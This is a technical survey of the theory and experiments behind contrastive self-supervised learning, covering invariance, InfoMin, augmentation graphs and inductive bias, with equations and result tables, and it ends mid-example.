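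The theorem assumes that f is smooth and invertible, so that the image determines its hidden variables, and that nearly all combinations of those variables can occur. Every style variable must also change in some of the pairs, over a continuous range of values. Under these conditions, any smooth encoder that minimises the objective satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The encoder therefore keeps all of the content and only the style information that the content implies.

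The proof starts from an encoder that outputs the content variables, rescaled so that they spread evenly. This encoder has a distance of zero and the highest possible entropy, so every other minimiser must achieve both. If the features depended on a style variable anywhere, changing that variable would change the features in a noticeable share of the pairs, and the distance would not be zero. The features therefore depend only on content. Because they also fill the whole space evenly, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that no two content values share the same features.

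In simulations with five content and five style variables, a regression on the features recovered the content almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of the variation that the regression predicts) of 0.98 to 1.00. Content was harder to recover from rendered images. Von Kügelgen and colleagues generated scenes showing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, with varying position, rotation and colours, then tested what they could predict from the features after contrastive training with different augmentations.

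| Augmentation | Accuracy on object class | R² for background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 28% | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% | 0.01 |

Cropping an image does not change the class of the object in it, so the class counts as content and the encoder should have kept it. But with small crops alone, classification accuracy was no better than guessing among the seven classes. The encoder had recorded the background colour, which was enough to match the crops. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that real augmentations break the theorem's assumptions, since distorting the colours creates combinations that the renderer never produces, and a crop changes several variables at once. When they changed the hidden variables directly and rendered a new image,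 the class was fully recoverable every time.

### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, give a rule for choosing augmentations, which they call the InfoMin principle. Let I(v₁; v₂) be the mutual information between two views, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. For a task with label y, the best views solve

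$$\min I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

Two views of an image must each contain everything the image reveals about the label, and they should share as little else as possible. For recognising ten equally common digits, ideal views share only the digit's identity, about 3.3 bits. Views that share less lose information the classifier needs, while views that share more leave irrelevant details in the features, which the classifier needs labels to learn to ignore.

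To test the rule, Tian and colleagues made videos of a digit moving across a photograph. One view was a sequence of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only chosen properties with a later frame. When the views shared only the digit, a linear classifier on the frozen features misread 16.8% of digits. When they shared both the digit and the background, the error was 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Too much shared information can therefore be as damaging as too little. In this case, the background gave the encoder an easier way to match views, and it learned almost nothing about the digit.

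Tian and colleagues took pairs of patches from ordinary photographs and increased the distance between them. Accuracy on later tasks rose and then fell, peaking at an offset of 128 pixels. They found similar peaks when they varied the strength of cropping and colour distortion. A stronger mix of augmentations based on these findings reached 73.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR with the same architecture.

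The constraint in the rule depends on y, so nobody can apply it without knowing something about the task. Tian and colleagues trained a network without labels to create views that share less information. The results varied widely between runs, and the network usually removed too much of the shared information. Adding a few thousand labels raised the average accuracy from 82.4% to 86.0%. The engineers who choose standard augmentations supply this knowledge of the task, so some of the apparent saving in labels comes from what people already know about photographs.

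### The SimCLR experiments on pairs of augmentations

Chen and colleagues tested augmentations singly and in pairs when they developed SimCLR. Because ImageNet photographs vary in size, they always cropped and resized both views, then applied the augmentations under test to only one. They trained an encoder for each combination and measured its accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe. No single augmentation produced good features, even though the networks could match positive pairs almost perfectly. The best combination was cropping with colour distortion. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports accuracies of 56.3% for this combination and 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

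In a separate experiment with the full method, raising the colour distortion from an eighth of its normal strength to full strength increased SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. This fits the invariance account, because a supervised network can learn from its labels when colour is irrelevant, while SimCLR can learn this only from the augmentations.

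But colour distortion also blocks the shortcut of matching crops by colour alone. In the experiments with rendered objects and moving digits, the encoder failed to learn the class when an easier clue was available. Some of the benefit of augmentation therefore comes from making the encoder learn about the class at all, which is different from saving labels by ignoring nuisances.

### Tasks that need what the encoder ignores

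If invariance explains the label savings, it should help only on tasks where the ignored property is irrelevant. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with the contrastive method MoCo-v2. One used only spatial augmentations (crops and flips), another only appearance changes (colour, greyscale and blur), and the third the default mixture of both.

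The encoders learned the intended invariances. After a change of hue, the appearance encoder's features had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, compared with 0.42 for the spatial encoder. After a rotation, which neither encoder was trained on, the similarity was 0.09 for the appearance encoder and 0.70 for the spatial encoder. The invariances also carried over to real changes. Between photographs of the same object from different angles, the similarity was 0.88 for the spatial encoder and 0.64 for the appearance encoder. This matters for explaining the label savings because a classifier has to handle natural differences between photographs.

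The effect on later tasks was large:

| Task | Spatial | Appearance | Default | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species (accuracy) | 74% | 20% | 83% | 21% |
| Caltech101 objects (accuracy) | 65% | 57% | 87% | 25% |
| Facial landmarks, 300W (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Facial landmarks, CelebA (R²) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The appearance encoder was no better than an untrained network at identifying flowers, and the spatial encoder was worse than an untrained one at locating points on faces in 300W. Yet the default encoder beat the spatial one on flowers, even though its training also discouraged it from using colour. Invariance to colour should have hurt its accuracy, so blocking shortcuts probably helped more than the invariance hurt. Ericsson and Gouk also fitted their classifiers on large labelled sets, so the table shows which information is easy to read from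 the features but does not directly measure how many labels each encoder saves.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, tested small numbers of labels. They first trained a linear probe on a MoCo encoder to tell whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that invariance should make harder. The probe got 61.1% right. Adding random rotation to the augmentations reduced this to 43.3% and also lowered accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 79.4%.

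One of their controls complicates this result. They gave both views of a photograph the same random rotation, so ignoring rotation no longer lowered the loss. Accuracy on the rotation task was still only 45.5%, so most of the drop did not depend on training the encoder to ignore rotation. The original encoder was trained without rotated photographs, which may have been easy to detect because they looked unusual.

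Xiao and colleagues built LooC, a method in which one encoder feeds several output heads. One head is trained to be invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others stays sensitive to one of them, so the encoder has to keep information about each augmentation. With five labelled examples for each of 102 flower species, LooC with colour and rotation scored 70.9%, against 67.9% for standard MoCo. MoCo with rotation and texture changes added reached 72.1%, the same as LooC with colour, rotation and texture. On flowers, more invariance was enough to account for the few-shot gain, perhaps because a flower looks much the same when rotated. The added augmentations reduced MoCo's accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 81.0% to 77.9%. LooC's advantage was clearer on a collection of 1,010 animal and plant species, where it scored 41.7% against 39.5%.

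Newer experiments find a similar trade-off. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) compares training methods on a robot control task that involves telling red objects from pink ones. Indiscriminate colour augmentation gave a success rate of 50.0%, while a method designed to preserve colour information reached 82.5%. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a training term that encourages equivariance, meaning that features change predictably when the image changes. Applying the term nearer the final layer made the features more equivariant but consistently lowered ImageNet accuracy. Applying it to an intermediate layer avoided most of this trade-off.

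An encoder can avoid this trade-off by recording colour along one direction and shape along another. *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation increased both invariance and equivariance in image networks. In the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 classifier, the equivariance score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. An encoder trained to ignore a change may therefore still contain information about it, at least before the final layer.

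### Why different dogs should have similar features

Even perfect invariance only guarantees that two augmented versions of the same photograph have the same features. To learn to recognise dogs from five labelled photographs, a classifier needs photographs of different dogs to have similar features.

Suppose we shuffle a good encoder's outputs so that all the views of one photograph receive the features that belonged to the views of another. As long as no two photographs can produce the same view, the result is still a consistent encoder. Its positive pairs are as close as before and its features are spread just as evenly, so the expected contrastive loss is exactly the same. But each photograph of a dog now has random photographs as neighbours, so a few labels don't help classify new photographs. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) also argues that pulling positive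 pairs together and spreading the features evenly are not enough to make the features useful.

The counting argument of Dubois and colleagues has this gap too. If each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs formed its own group, 5,000 labels (five per class) would give a worst-case error of 99.6%. Assran and colleagues reached 72.1% accuracy with that many labels, so real encoders must bring different photographs together. One ideal arrangement in the theory places every group at the same distance from every other, which would put a photograph of a dog as far from another dog as from a lorry. For two classes of N photographs arranged this way, the directional CDNV is zero, because some linear boundary separates them perfectly. The ordinary CDNV is N − 1, or about 1,280 for typical ImageNet classes, and a few labels would not be enough to find that boundary.

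An encoder with 2,048 features has too few dimensions for this arrangement, so it must place some photographs closer together than others. Invariance does not determine which ones. Dubois and colleagues trained a network to sort 100,000 photographs into at most 16,384 groups, so many photographs had to share a group. But if no two photographs could produce the same view, an arbitrary even assignment would have achieved as low a loss as a meaningful one.

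The content–style theorem requires the encoder to be smooth, which rules out a random shuffle. It still allows severe distortions, because h can be any smooth invertible function that keeps the features evenly spread. Suppose there are two content variables, and the classes occupy the left and right halves of a square. Rotating each point around the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, can wind the two halves into interlocking spirals. This preserves area, so the entropy is the same, and positive pairs still coincide. The encoder has kept all the content, but no straight boundary separates the classes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns what information the features contain, not how they are arranged. In their simulations, a linear regression recovered the content with an R² of 0.98, much better than the theorem guarantees. InfoMin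 has the same limitation, because an invertible distortion of the features does not change their mutual information with the label.

The invariance account therefore needs something that connects different photographs of the same class. One possibility is that their augmented views are sometimes identical or nearly so. A close crop of one dog's fur may look like a crop of another's, and an encoder that gives each dog's views similar features would then have to give the two dogs similar features too. The other possibility is that a real network cannot easily learn a shuffled or twisted arrangement of features, because it tends to give similar-looking images similar features even when the loss does not require it.

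## Do overlapping augmentations link examples of the same class?

*Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how contrastive training could group images of cars together without labels. A close crop of one car's wheel can look much like a close crop of another's. If two cars can produce the same crop, training pulls the features of both towards those of the crop. Two cars with no crop in common can still be grouped through a third car whose wheel looks like one's and whose headlight looks like the other's.

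Wang and colleagues call this augmentation overlap. This overlap would rule out the shuffled encoder that invariance allows, because giving one car arbitrary features would separate that car from a view it shares with other cars. Theorists reached this idea by gradually weakening a much stronger assumption about where positive pairs come from.

### Positive pairs as independent examples of a class

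Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that every input belongs to a hidden class and that a positive pair is two independent draws from the same class, such as two different photographs of dogs rather than two crops of one photograph. The later labelled tasks use the same hidden classes.

With one negative example x⁻ for each positive pair (x, x⁺), the contrastive loss is

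$$L_{\text{un}} = E\,\ell\big(f(x)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big),$$

where ℓ is a convex function such as max(0, 1 − v). Because x⁺ and x⁻ are independent draws from their classes, their features average to the class means μ and μ′. For a convex function, replacing random quantities by their averages can only lower the expected loss (Jensen's inequality), so L_un is at least the average of ℓ(f(x)·(μ − μ′)). This is the loss of a classifier that picks the class whose mean has the larger inner product with the features. With probability τ the negative example comes from the same class as the pair, which makes the two means equal and the loss 1. Rearranging gives

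$$L_{\text{class}} \le \frac{L_{\text{un}}-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With 100 equally common classes, τ is 0.01, so a contrastive loss of 0.2 would guarantee an average error of at most 19% on two-class tasks.

The contrastive loss may not get that low, even when good features exist. If features vary a lot within a class, the loss on negatives from the same class averages more than 1. Arora and colleagues construct small examples in which one encoder separates two classes perfectly, yet has a higher contrastive loss than an encoder that maps every input to zero.

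One test of the theory used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and drew positive pairs from the same class. Class means computed from five labelled images gave 90.6% accuracy, averaged over pairs of classes, compared with 92.0% for means computed from all the labels. With 50 labelled images per class, the contrastive encoder beat a network trained only on those images by about 5 points on two-class tasks and almost 4 points on all 100 classes. Because the pairs were formed using the labels, the experiment shows how useful independent pairs would be but doesn't test whether augmentation can supply them.

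Augmentation clearly doesn't make the two views in a positive pair exactly independent within their class, since two crops of a red car both tend to be red. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, a 2025 extension of the work by Wang and colleagues, estimates that positive pairs in CIFAR-10 are 3.8 times as probable as they would be under such independence. The estimate may exaggerate the dependence because it uses feature similarities from a SimCLR encoder already trained to match such pairs.

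*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption for narrower hidden classes, such as one specific type of car. Two crops are closer to independent once the type of car is fixed. But the guarantee then applies to telling types of car apart, and does less to explain why a few labels are enough for the broad class "car". At the extreme, if each photograph is its own class, two random crops are exactly independent, but the theorem doesn't describe how different photographs relate.

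### A graph of all possible views

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, drop the independence assumption. Two very different French bulldogs may share no view, but a sequence of other French bulldogs can connect them, with each dog resembling the next. To make this precise, they define the augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the views that any image in the population could produce, including images that are not in the training set. The weight of the edge between views x and x′ is

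$$w_{xx'} = E_{\bar x}\big[A(x\mid\bar x)\,A(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

where A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmenting image x̄ produces x. The weight is therefore the probability that a random positive pair is exactly (x, x′). A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog usually have a weight of almost zero, because no single photograph is likely to produce both.

HaoChen and colleagues then train the encoder with the spectral contrastive loss,

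$$L(f) = -2\,E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + E\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big].$$

The first term rewards similar features within positive pairs, and the second penalises large inner products, positive or negative, between the features of independently drawn views. In the paper's tests on image benchmarks, encoders trained with this loss matched or outperformed several established contrastive methods.

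This loss is useful because its minimum has a known form. Let w_x be the total weight of the edges at x, and let Ā be the matrix with entries w_xx′/√(w_x w_x′). Expanding the squared difference between Ā and the matrix of inner products √(w_x w_x′) f(x)·f(x′) gives L(f) plus a constant. An encoder with k features therefore minimises the loss when these inner products approximate Ā as closely as possible. By a classical theorem, the best approximation uses the k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues.

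The graph's Laplacian, I − Ā, has the same eigenvectors and is often easier to work with. If all views are equally common and an eigenvector has variance 1, its Laplacian eigenvalue is half its average squared change between the two views in a positive pair. The loss therefore favours the features that change least between views of the same image, provided they are uncorrelated with each other.

### Four views and two classes

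A graph with four nodes is small enough to solve by hand. Let A₁ and A₂ be views of class A, and B₁ and B₂ views of class B, all equally common. Given the first view in a positive pair, the second is the same view with probability s, the other view of the same class with probability p, and each view of the other class with probability q, so that s + p + 2q = 1. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian are:

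| Feature | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Eigenvalue | With s = 0.6, p = 0.3, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4q | 0.2 |
| Difference within A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2p + 2q | 0.7 |
| Difference within B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2p + 2q | 0.7 |

An encoder with two features keeps the constant and whichever other feature has the smallest eigenvalue. The class feature has eigenvalue 4q and the others have 2p + 2q, so the encoder keeps the class if q < p. This means a view only has to overlap more with the other view of its own class than with each view of the other class.

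With the numbers in the table, both views of class A get the features (1, 0.89) and both views of class B get (1, −0.89), so one label per class is enough to classify all four views. The loss is −1.64. If the encoder instead grouped A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, the lowest loss it could reach would be −1.09. The correct grouping therefore has the lower loss, even though the loss does not use class labels.

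Suppose stronger augmentation changes p to 0.1 and q to 0.15. The class feature now has an eigenvalue of 0.6, and the differences within classes have eigenvalues of 0.5. So the encoder discards the class and keeps a difference between views of the same class, and no number of labels can recover the class from its output.

If p and q are both zero, no two views form a pair, all four eigenvalues are zero, and every grouping has the same loss of −2. This is the smallest case of the shuffled encoder described earlier.

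The example also shows how this assumption is weaker than independence. HaoChen and colleagues describe a walk that starts at one view and repeatedly jumps to another view of the same image. Arora and colleagues in effect require the walk's position after a single jump to depend only on its starting class. HaoChen and colleagues allow many jumps, as long as the influence of the starting view fades sooner than that of the starting class. With the table's numbers, a walk that starts at A₁ is at A₁ after three jumps with probability 39%, at A₂ with 36%, and in class B with only 24%.

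### The error bound

For a task with r classes and an encoder with at least 2r features, HaoChen and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier has an error of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^{2}}\right).$$

The numerator α measures how much augmentation mixes the classes. It is the chance that the best possible guess of an image's class from one view is wrong. If no view could come from images of two different classes, α would be zero.

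The denominator measures how hard it is to split the graph without cutting much edge weight. For any group of views, some fraction of the group's total edge weight is on edges that leave the group. The score of a split into m groups is the highest of these fractions, and ρ_m is the lowest score that any such split can achieve. If the graph consists of ten tight clusters, a split into ten groups cuts almost no edges and ρ₁₀ is close to zero, but a split into eleven has to break a cluster, so ρ₁₁ is much larger.

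The number of features, k, determines which ρ applies, so an encoder needs roughly twice as many features as the graph has clusters. The clusters may be finer than the classes. Dogs could form one cluster per breed, with no links between breeds, and the bound would still apply to telling dogs from cats. Õ omits a constant and a factor that grows with log k. Ignoring these, α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1 give a bound of 1% on the error.

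For the core of the proof, take two classes and N equally common views, and let g list each view's correct label, 0 or 1. Labels rarely differ within a positive pair, so g changes little across edges, and its total change, gᵀ(I − Ā)g, is at most Nα. Any part of g that the k features cannot express lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at least λ_{k+1}, the first eigenvalue left out. The squared length of that part is therefore at most Nα/λ_{k+1}, so a linear function of the features predicts the labels with a mean squared error of at most α/λ_{k+1}. A version of Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to cuts, then replaces λ_{k+1} with ρ². In the four-node graph, this argument bounds the mean squared error at 0.05/0.7, or about 0.07, while the actual error is zero.

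HaoChen and colleagues apply the theorem to classes that are wide compared with the distance between them. Each class is a Gaussian cloud that a smooth function has bent and stretched, and the only augmentation is a small amount of random noise. Methods that cluster points by distance don't work here, because two members of one class can be much further apart than the class centres. The graph still separates the classes, because many small steps link each whole cloud but almost never cross the gap to another.

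When α and ρ are both zero, as with p = q = 0, the bound becomes 0/0. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* raises this as an objection. The bound also fails if the encoder has too few features for the number of clusters, though two were enough in the four-node graph.

The bound assumes the best linear classifier, which might need unlimited labels to find. A second theorem adds a term for fitting the classifier to n labelled examples. This term falls as 1/√n and doesn't depend on the network's size, which supports the claim that pretraining reduces the need for labels. But for two classes the theorem requires at least ten features, which makes the term at least 44√(10/n), up to a constant. If that constant is 1, the term falls below 50% only at about 77,000 labels.

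The conclusion can be stronger in the ideal case where the graph splits into clusters with no edges between them and the encoder has one feature per cluster. All the views in a cluster then get the same features, so one labelled example determines the predicted label for the whole cluster. This is like the counting argument of Dubois and colleagues, except that a cluster can now contain many different photographs.

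### Chains of images within a class

Wang and colleagues use a simpler graph to analyse the standard contrastive loss. Its nodes are the training images, and two images have an edge if some augmentation of one gives exactly the same view as some augmentation of the other. They make three assumptions:

- Augmentation never changes an image's class.
- Within each class, a path of edges connects every two images.
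- Training gives all views of an image identical features.

Two images joined by an edge share a view, so they have the same features. The same holds for each pair of neighbours along the path, so every image in the class has the same features. Contrastive loss and classification loss then differ only by a constant and an error that shrinks as the number of negatives, M, grows.

The 2025 extension relaxes the first and third assumptions. Let β be the chance that the two views in a positive pair have different labels, ε the greatest distance between the features of two such views, and D the greatest number of edges needed to get from one image to another in its class. With features of length 1,

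$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\beta} + \frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

This is demanding. The classification loss is 0 for an encoder that gives every image the same features, and about −0.93 for one that produces perfectly collapsed, evenly spaced features for ten classes. SimCLR's 8,190 negatives make the last term only 0.03, but a 1% chance of differing labels adds 0.4, nearly half the range. Paths of five edges and a feature distance of 0.1 add 1.0, more than the entire range, even though two views at that distance already have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

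The ideal version of the theorem also implies that each class collapses to a point, but Luthra and colleagues found that plenty of variation within classes remains after pretraining. Either the paths are incomplete or training doesn't align the views closely enough. HaoChen's bound fits this finding better because it allows separate clusters within a class and requires only that some linear combination of the features predict the label.

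### Views that are close but not identical

Exact overlap between photographs is a strong assumption, so other theories measure how close their views are. Huang, Yi and Zhao describe an augmentation by two numbers, σ and δ. Each class has a main part, containing at least a fraction σ of its images, in which any two images have at least one pair of views within a distance δ. Stronger augmentation concentrates the class by making δ smaller. Under this definition, views need only be similar rather than identical, but two images can no longer be linked through a chain of other images, because every pair in the main part must be directly close. Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for every pair to be that close.

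*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, from May 2025, bounds the classification loss without assuming either connected classes or independent pairs. Its bound contains two distances, both between feature vectors:

- The first compares a view of one image with the closest view of another image in the same class, averaged over such pairs of images.
- The second is the greatest distance between two views of the same image, averaged over images and multiplied by 5.

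Stronger augmentation tends to reduce the first distance, because different dogs become easier to confuse, but it also tends to increase the second, because the views of each dog become more varied. The best strength balances these two effects. If the original image's features equal the average over its views, the factor of 5 becomes 1.

The bound also divides its other terms by the probability that no negative example shares the class of the positive pair. With 1,000 equally common classes and SimCLR's 8,190 negatives, this multiplies those terms by about 3,600, so the bound is not useful for training at that scale. The trade-off between the two distances doesn't depend on this factor, and *An Augmentation-Aware Theory* notes that other ways of treating the negatives could replace it.

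### Changing the strength of the augmentation

Overlap theory predicts that accuracy should rise and then fall as augmentation gets stronger. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with two classes on opposite patches of a sphere in three-dimensional space. They augmented each point by moving it at random within a radius r, and trained a network with one hidden layer on 5,000 points. With r = 0, the learned features mixed the two classes. With r = 0.1, overlapping augmentations connected all the points within each class but none across classes, and test accuracy was 100%. With r = 1.5, the two classes were also connected to each other, and accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The results of the 2025 version of the experiment follow the same pattern, with the best at r = 0.5.

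They also trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, using random crops as the augmentation. To draw the graph, they took a random subset of test images, augmented each 20 times, and joined two images if their closest views were within a small distance of each other in a pretrained network's feature space.

| Share of the image each crop keeps | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Edges in the graph |
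|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Very few, all within a class |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

If edges joined images at random, about 90% would connect images of different classes, so the smallest crops carry almost no information about which images share a class. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, so a crop covering 3% of it is smaller than six by six pixels.

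These results agree with the theory, but they also agree with InfoMin, which predicts the same rise and fall because nearly complete crops share too much information and tiny ones share too little. The graph also measures overlap only indirectly. A pretrained network was used to determine which views were close, so some of the edges may reflect how that network represents similarity and not the augmentation.

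Wang and colleagues devised a measure that doesn't require labels. The confusion ratio is the share of views whose nearest neighbour in feature space comes from a different image. If overlap drives the learning, this ratio should be high at the start, when views of different images are hard to tell apart, and low at the end, when training has brought the views of each image together. They combine the two values as

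$$\text{ARC} = \frac{1-\text{confusion after training}}{1-\text{confusion before training}}.$$

The 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10 covered 33 settings with different crops, colour changes and combinations of augmentations. A linear classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.954 with a refined form of this measure and 0.905 with accuracy at predicting an image's rotation. The contrastive loss was a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy, since in most cases it stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

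This is good evidence that a low loss doesn't guarantee useful features and that the choice of augmentation matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence for chains of overlapping views. A high score means that matching views was difficult at first and the encoder learned to do it, which would also happen if strong augmentation worked by blocking shortcuts. Separating these explanations would require comparing augmentations that make matching equally difficult but link different sets of images.

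### How quickly the error falls with more labels

If overlapping augmentations connect examples of the same class, labels should spread along those connections. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) uses this to bound the error in terms of n, the total number of labelled examples. The bound falls as 1/n, so halving it takes twice as many labels, compared with four times as many for the usual supervised learning guarantee, which falls as 1/√n.

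The method starts with a fixed pool of images and an augmentation graph over them. It gives every image a score for each class, chosen to fit the known labels while changing little across edges. A constant λ sets the weight of this smoothness penalty. The proof asks how much the score of a labelled image would change if its label were missing. Because each label contributes only 1/n of the total fit, the change is at most proportional to 1/(λn), and the loss on images without labels can exceed the loss with every label known by only a similar amount. Johnson and Zhang developed this argument for general graphs in 2007, and Oberman applies it to the augmentation graph. The result is

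$$E[\text{error}] \le \frac{C}{n} + R,$$

where R is proportional to the weight of the edges that join different classes, after a correction for how many connections each image has. If augmentation never mixes classes, R is essentially zero.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled images are a random sample from the pool.
- The loss is convex, and its slope is limited.
- The graph splits almost cleanly into q connected pieces, each containing one class, and the smallest piece is not much smaller than the average.
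- The margin that separates correct from incorrect scores doesn't shrink as the pool grows.

The constant C is proportional to q. If the pieces are very unequal, the guarantee weakens towards √(q/n). The guarantee covers only the images in the pool, and Oberman leaves extending it to new images as an open problem.

Much of the improvement comes from assuming that each piece contains a single class. Suppose there are ten such pieces of equal size, and a classifier copies each label to the whole of its piece. With 50 random labels, the counting formula of Dubois and colleagues gives an error of at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, whereas q/n is 20%. Ordinary supervised learning can also achieve a 1/n rate when some classifier in the permitted family makes no errors. The new bound is more informative about imperfect augmentation, because it shows which edges increase the error.

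Oberman checked the theory on an artificial graph with 6,000 nodes in ten equal classes. The effect of removing one of n labels fell in proportion to 1/n, as the proof predicts. With every label known, the squared loss rose linearly with the weight of the edges between classes, but the classification error stayed at zero. This favours a second form of the bound, (C/n)(1 + R), in which links between classes increase the number of labels needed but don't set a minimum error that more labels cannot reduce.

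The only test on real images used a frozen SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10. A classifier that used the graph and an ordinary linear classifier both reached the encoder's reported accuracy of 90.1% with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels. Oberman's explanation is that pretraining had already smoothed the features along the graph. The experiment did not measure the edges between classes or test the 1/n rate, and it used about 200 labels per class, far more than a handful.

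The number of connected pieces may be a serious problem for real images. HaoChen and colleagues point out that a graph built only from the images in a dataset would have almost no edges, because two images almost never produce the same view. Each image would be its own piece, so q would be about 50,000 for CIFAR-10. With 2,000 labels, q/n would be 25, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Adding images helps only slowly. If images vary in d independent directions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about 2^d times as many images, or roughly a million times as many when d is 20.

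HaoChen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the graph of all possible images, which includes the intermediate bulldogs even if nobody has photographed them. The encoder isn't trained on those images, so the theory assumes that the family of networks contains an encoder that minimises the loss on the full graph, and that the family is limited enough for a low loss on the training images to imply a low loss on the rest. The overlap explanation therefore still depends on the network generalising beyond the training images.

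## Does the network architecture do what the augmentations do not?

The overlap account assumes that different photographs of the same class sometimes produce the same view. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. For each class, they trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 training images an augmented view came from. If different images often produced the same view, no classifier could reliably identify the source. Yet on new views of the same images, the networks chose the right image more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the ten classes, compared with 0.02% for random guessing.

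The crops in this test kept at least 30% of each image, which made them easier to trace to their source. The most successful crops in the experiments by Wang and colleagues kept as little as 8%, and a small patch of fur is harder to trace to one cat. The test also covered only training images. In their conference slides, Saunshi and colleagues say that overlap among all possible images is still an open question, and the theory of HaoChen and colleagues uses that larger graph. But an encoder trains only on the images in the dataset. If those share almost no views, something other than exact overlap must stop the encoder from giving each cat unrelated features. Saunshi and colleagues argue that it is inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

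### How bad a low-loss encoder can be

Augmentations are disjoint if no two images can produce the same view. For this case, Saunshi and colleagues prove how much damage the kind of shuffle described earlier can do. Take N equally common images, half in each of two classes, and an encoder with d features. The proof has three steps:

- Give all views of an image the average of their features. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise it, and each image now has a single feature vector.
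- Swap these vectors between images in any order. The loss compares every image with every other equally often, so it stays the same.
- Count the possible labellings. Swapping the vectors is equivalent to leaving them in place and swapping the labels, which can produce nearly 2^N labellings. A linear classifier with d weights can produce at most about N^d, which is far fewer when d is much smaller than N. Most labellings are therefore far from any that a linear classifier can produce.

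It follows that some shuffle leaves even the best linear classifier with an error of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

For 1.28 million images and 2,048 features, the constants in the proof give an error of 39%, and nearly all shuffles are about as bad. More labels would not reduce this error, because no linear classifier does better on these features.

Many encoders fix the length of their feature vectors at 1, which rules out the averaging step because an average of different unit vectors has length less than 1. For these encoders, the proof instead swaps the features of individual views, so that image A's view with a particular crop and tint gets the features of image B's view with the same crop and tint. This works if augmentation draws its random settings from the same distribution for every image, as standard pipelines do, and if different settings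 always give different views.

Any guarantee based only on the augmentations, the number of features and the loss value must hold for the shuffled encoder as well as the original. When the views are disjoint, the error bound it gives therefore cannot be much below 50%. This applies to the bound of HaoChen and colleagues, whose graph splits into one piece per image when the views are disjoint.

Rare overlaps between views of different images hardly improve the guarantee. Let τ be the lowest possible error in identifying a view's source image. Saunshi and colleagues show that the first Laplacian eigenvalue the encoder leaves out is at most 2τ/(1 − d/N), which is about 0.01 if τ is 0.005 and d is small. If an encoder does not reach the minimum loss, the bound divides the excess loss by the square of a gap between eigenvalues. That square is at most 0.0001 in this example, so even a tiny excess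 makes the guarantee useless.

### A worked example

Saunshi and colleagues built an example where they could write down both a useful solution and a useless one. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten numbers. Augmentation leaves those ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by random factors between 0 and 1.

Views of different inputs never overlap under these augmentations, even though the augmentations look ideal because they change only irrelevant numbers. Shrinking a number does not change its sign, so you can tell from the signs in a view exactly which input it came from.

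| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Lowest possible loss, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
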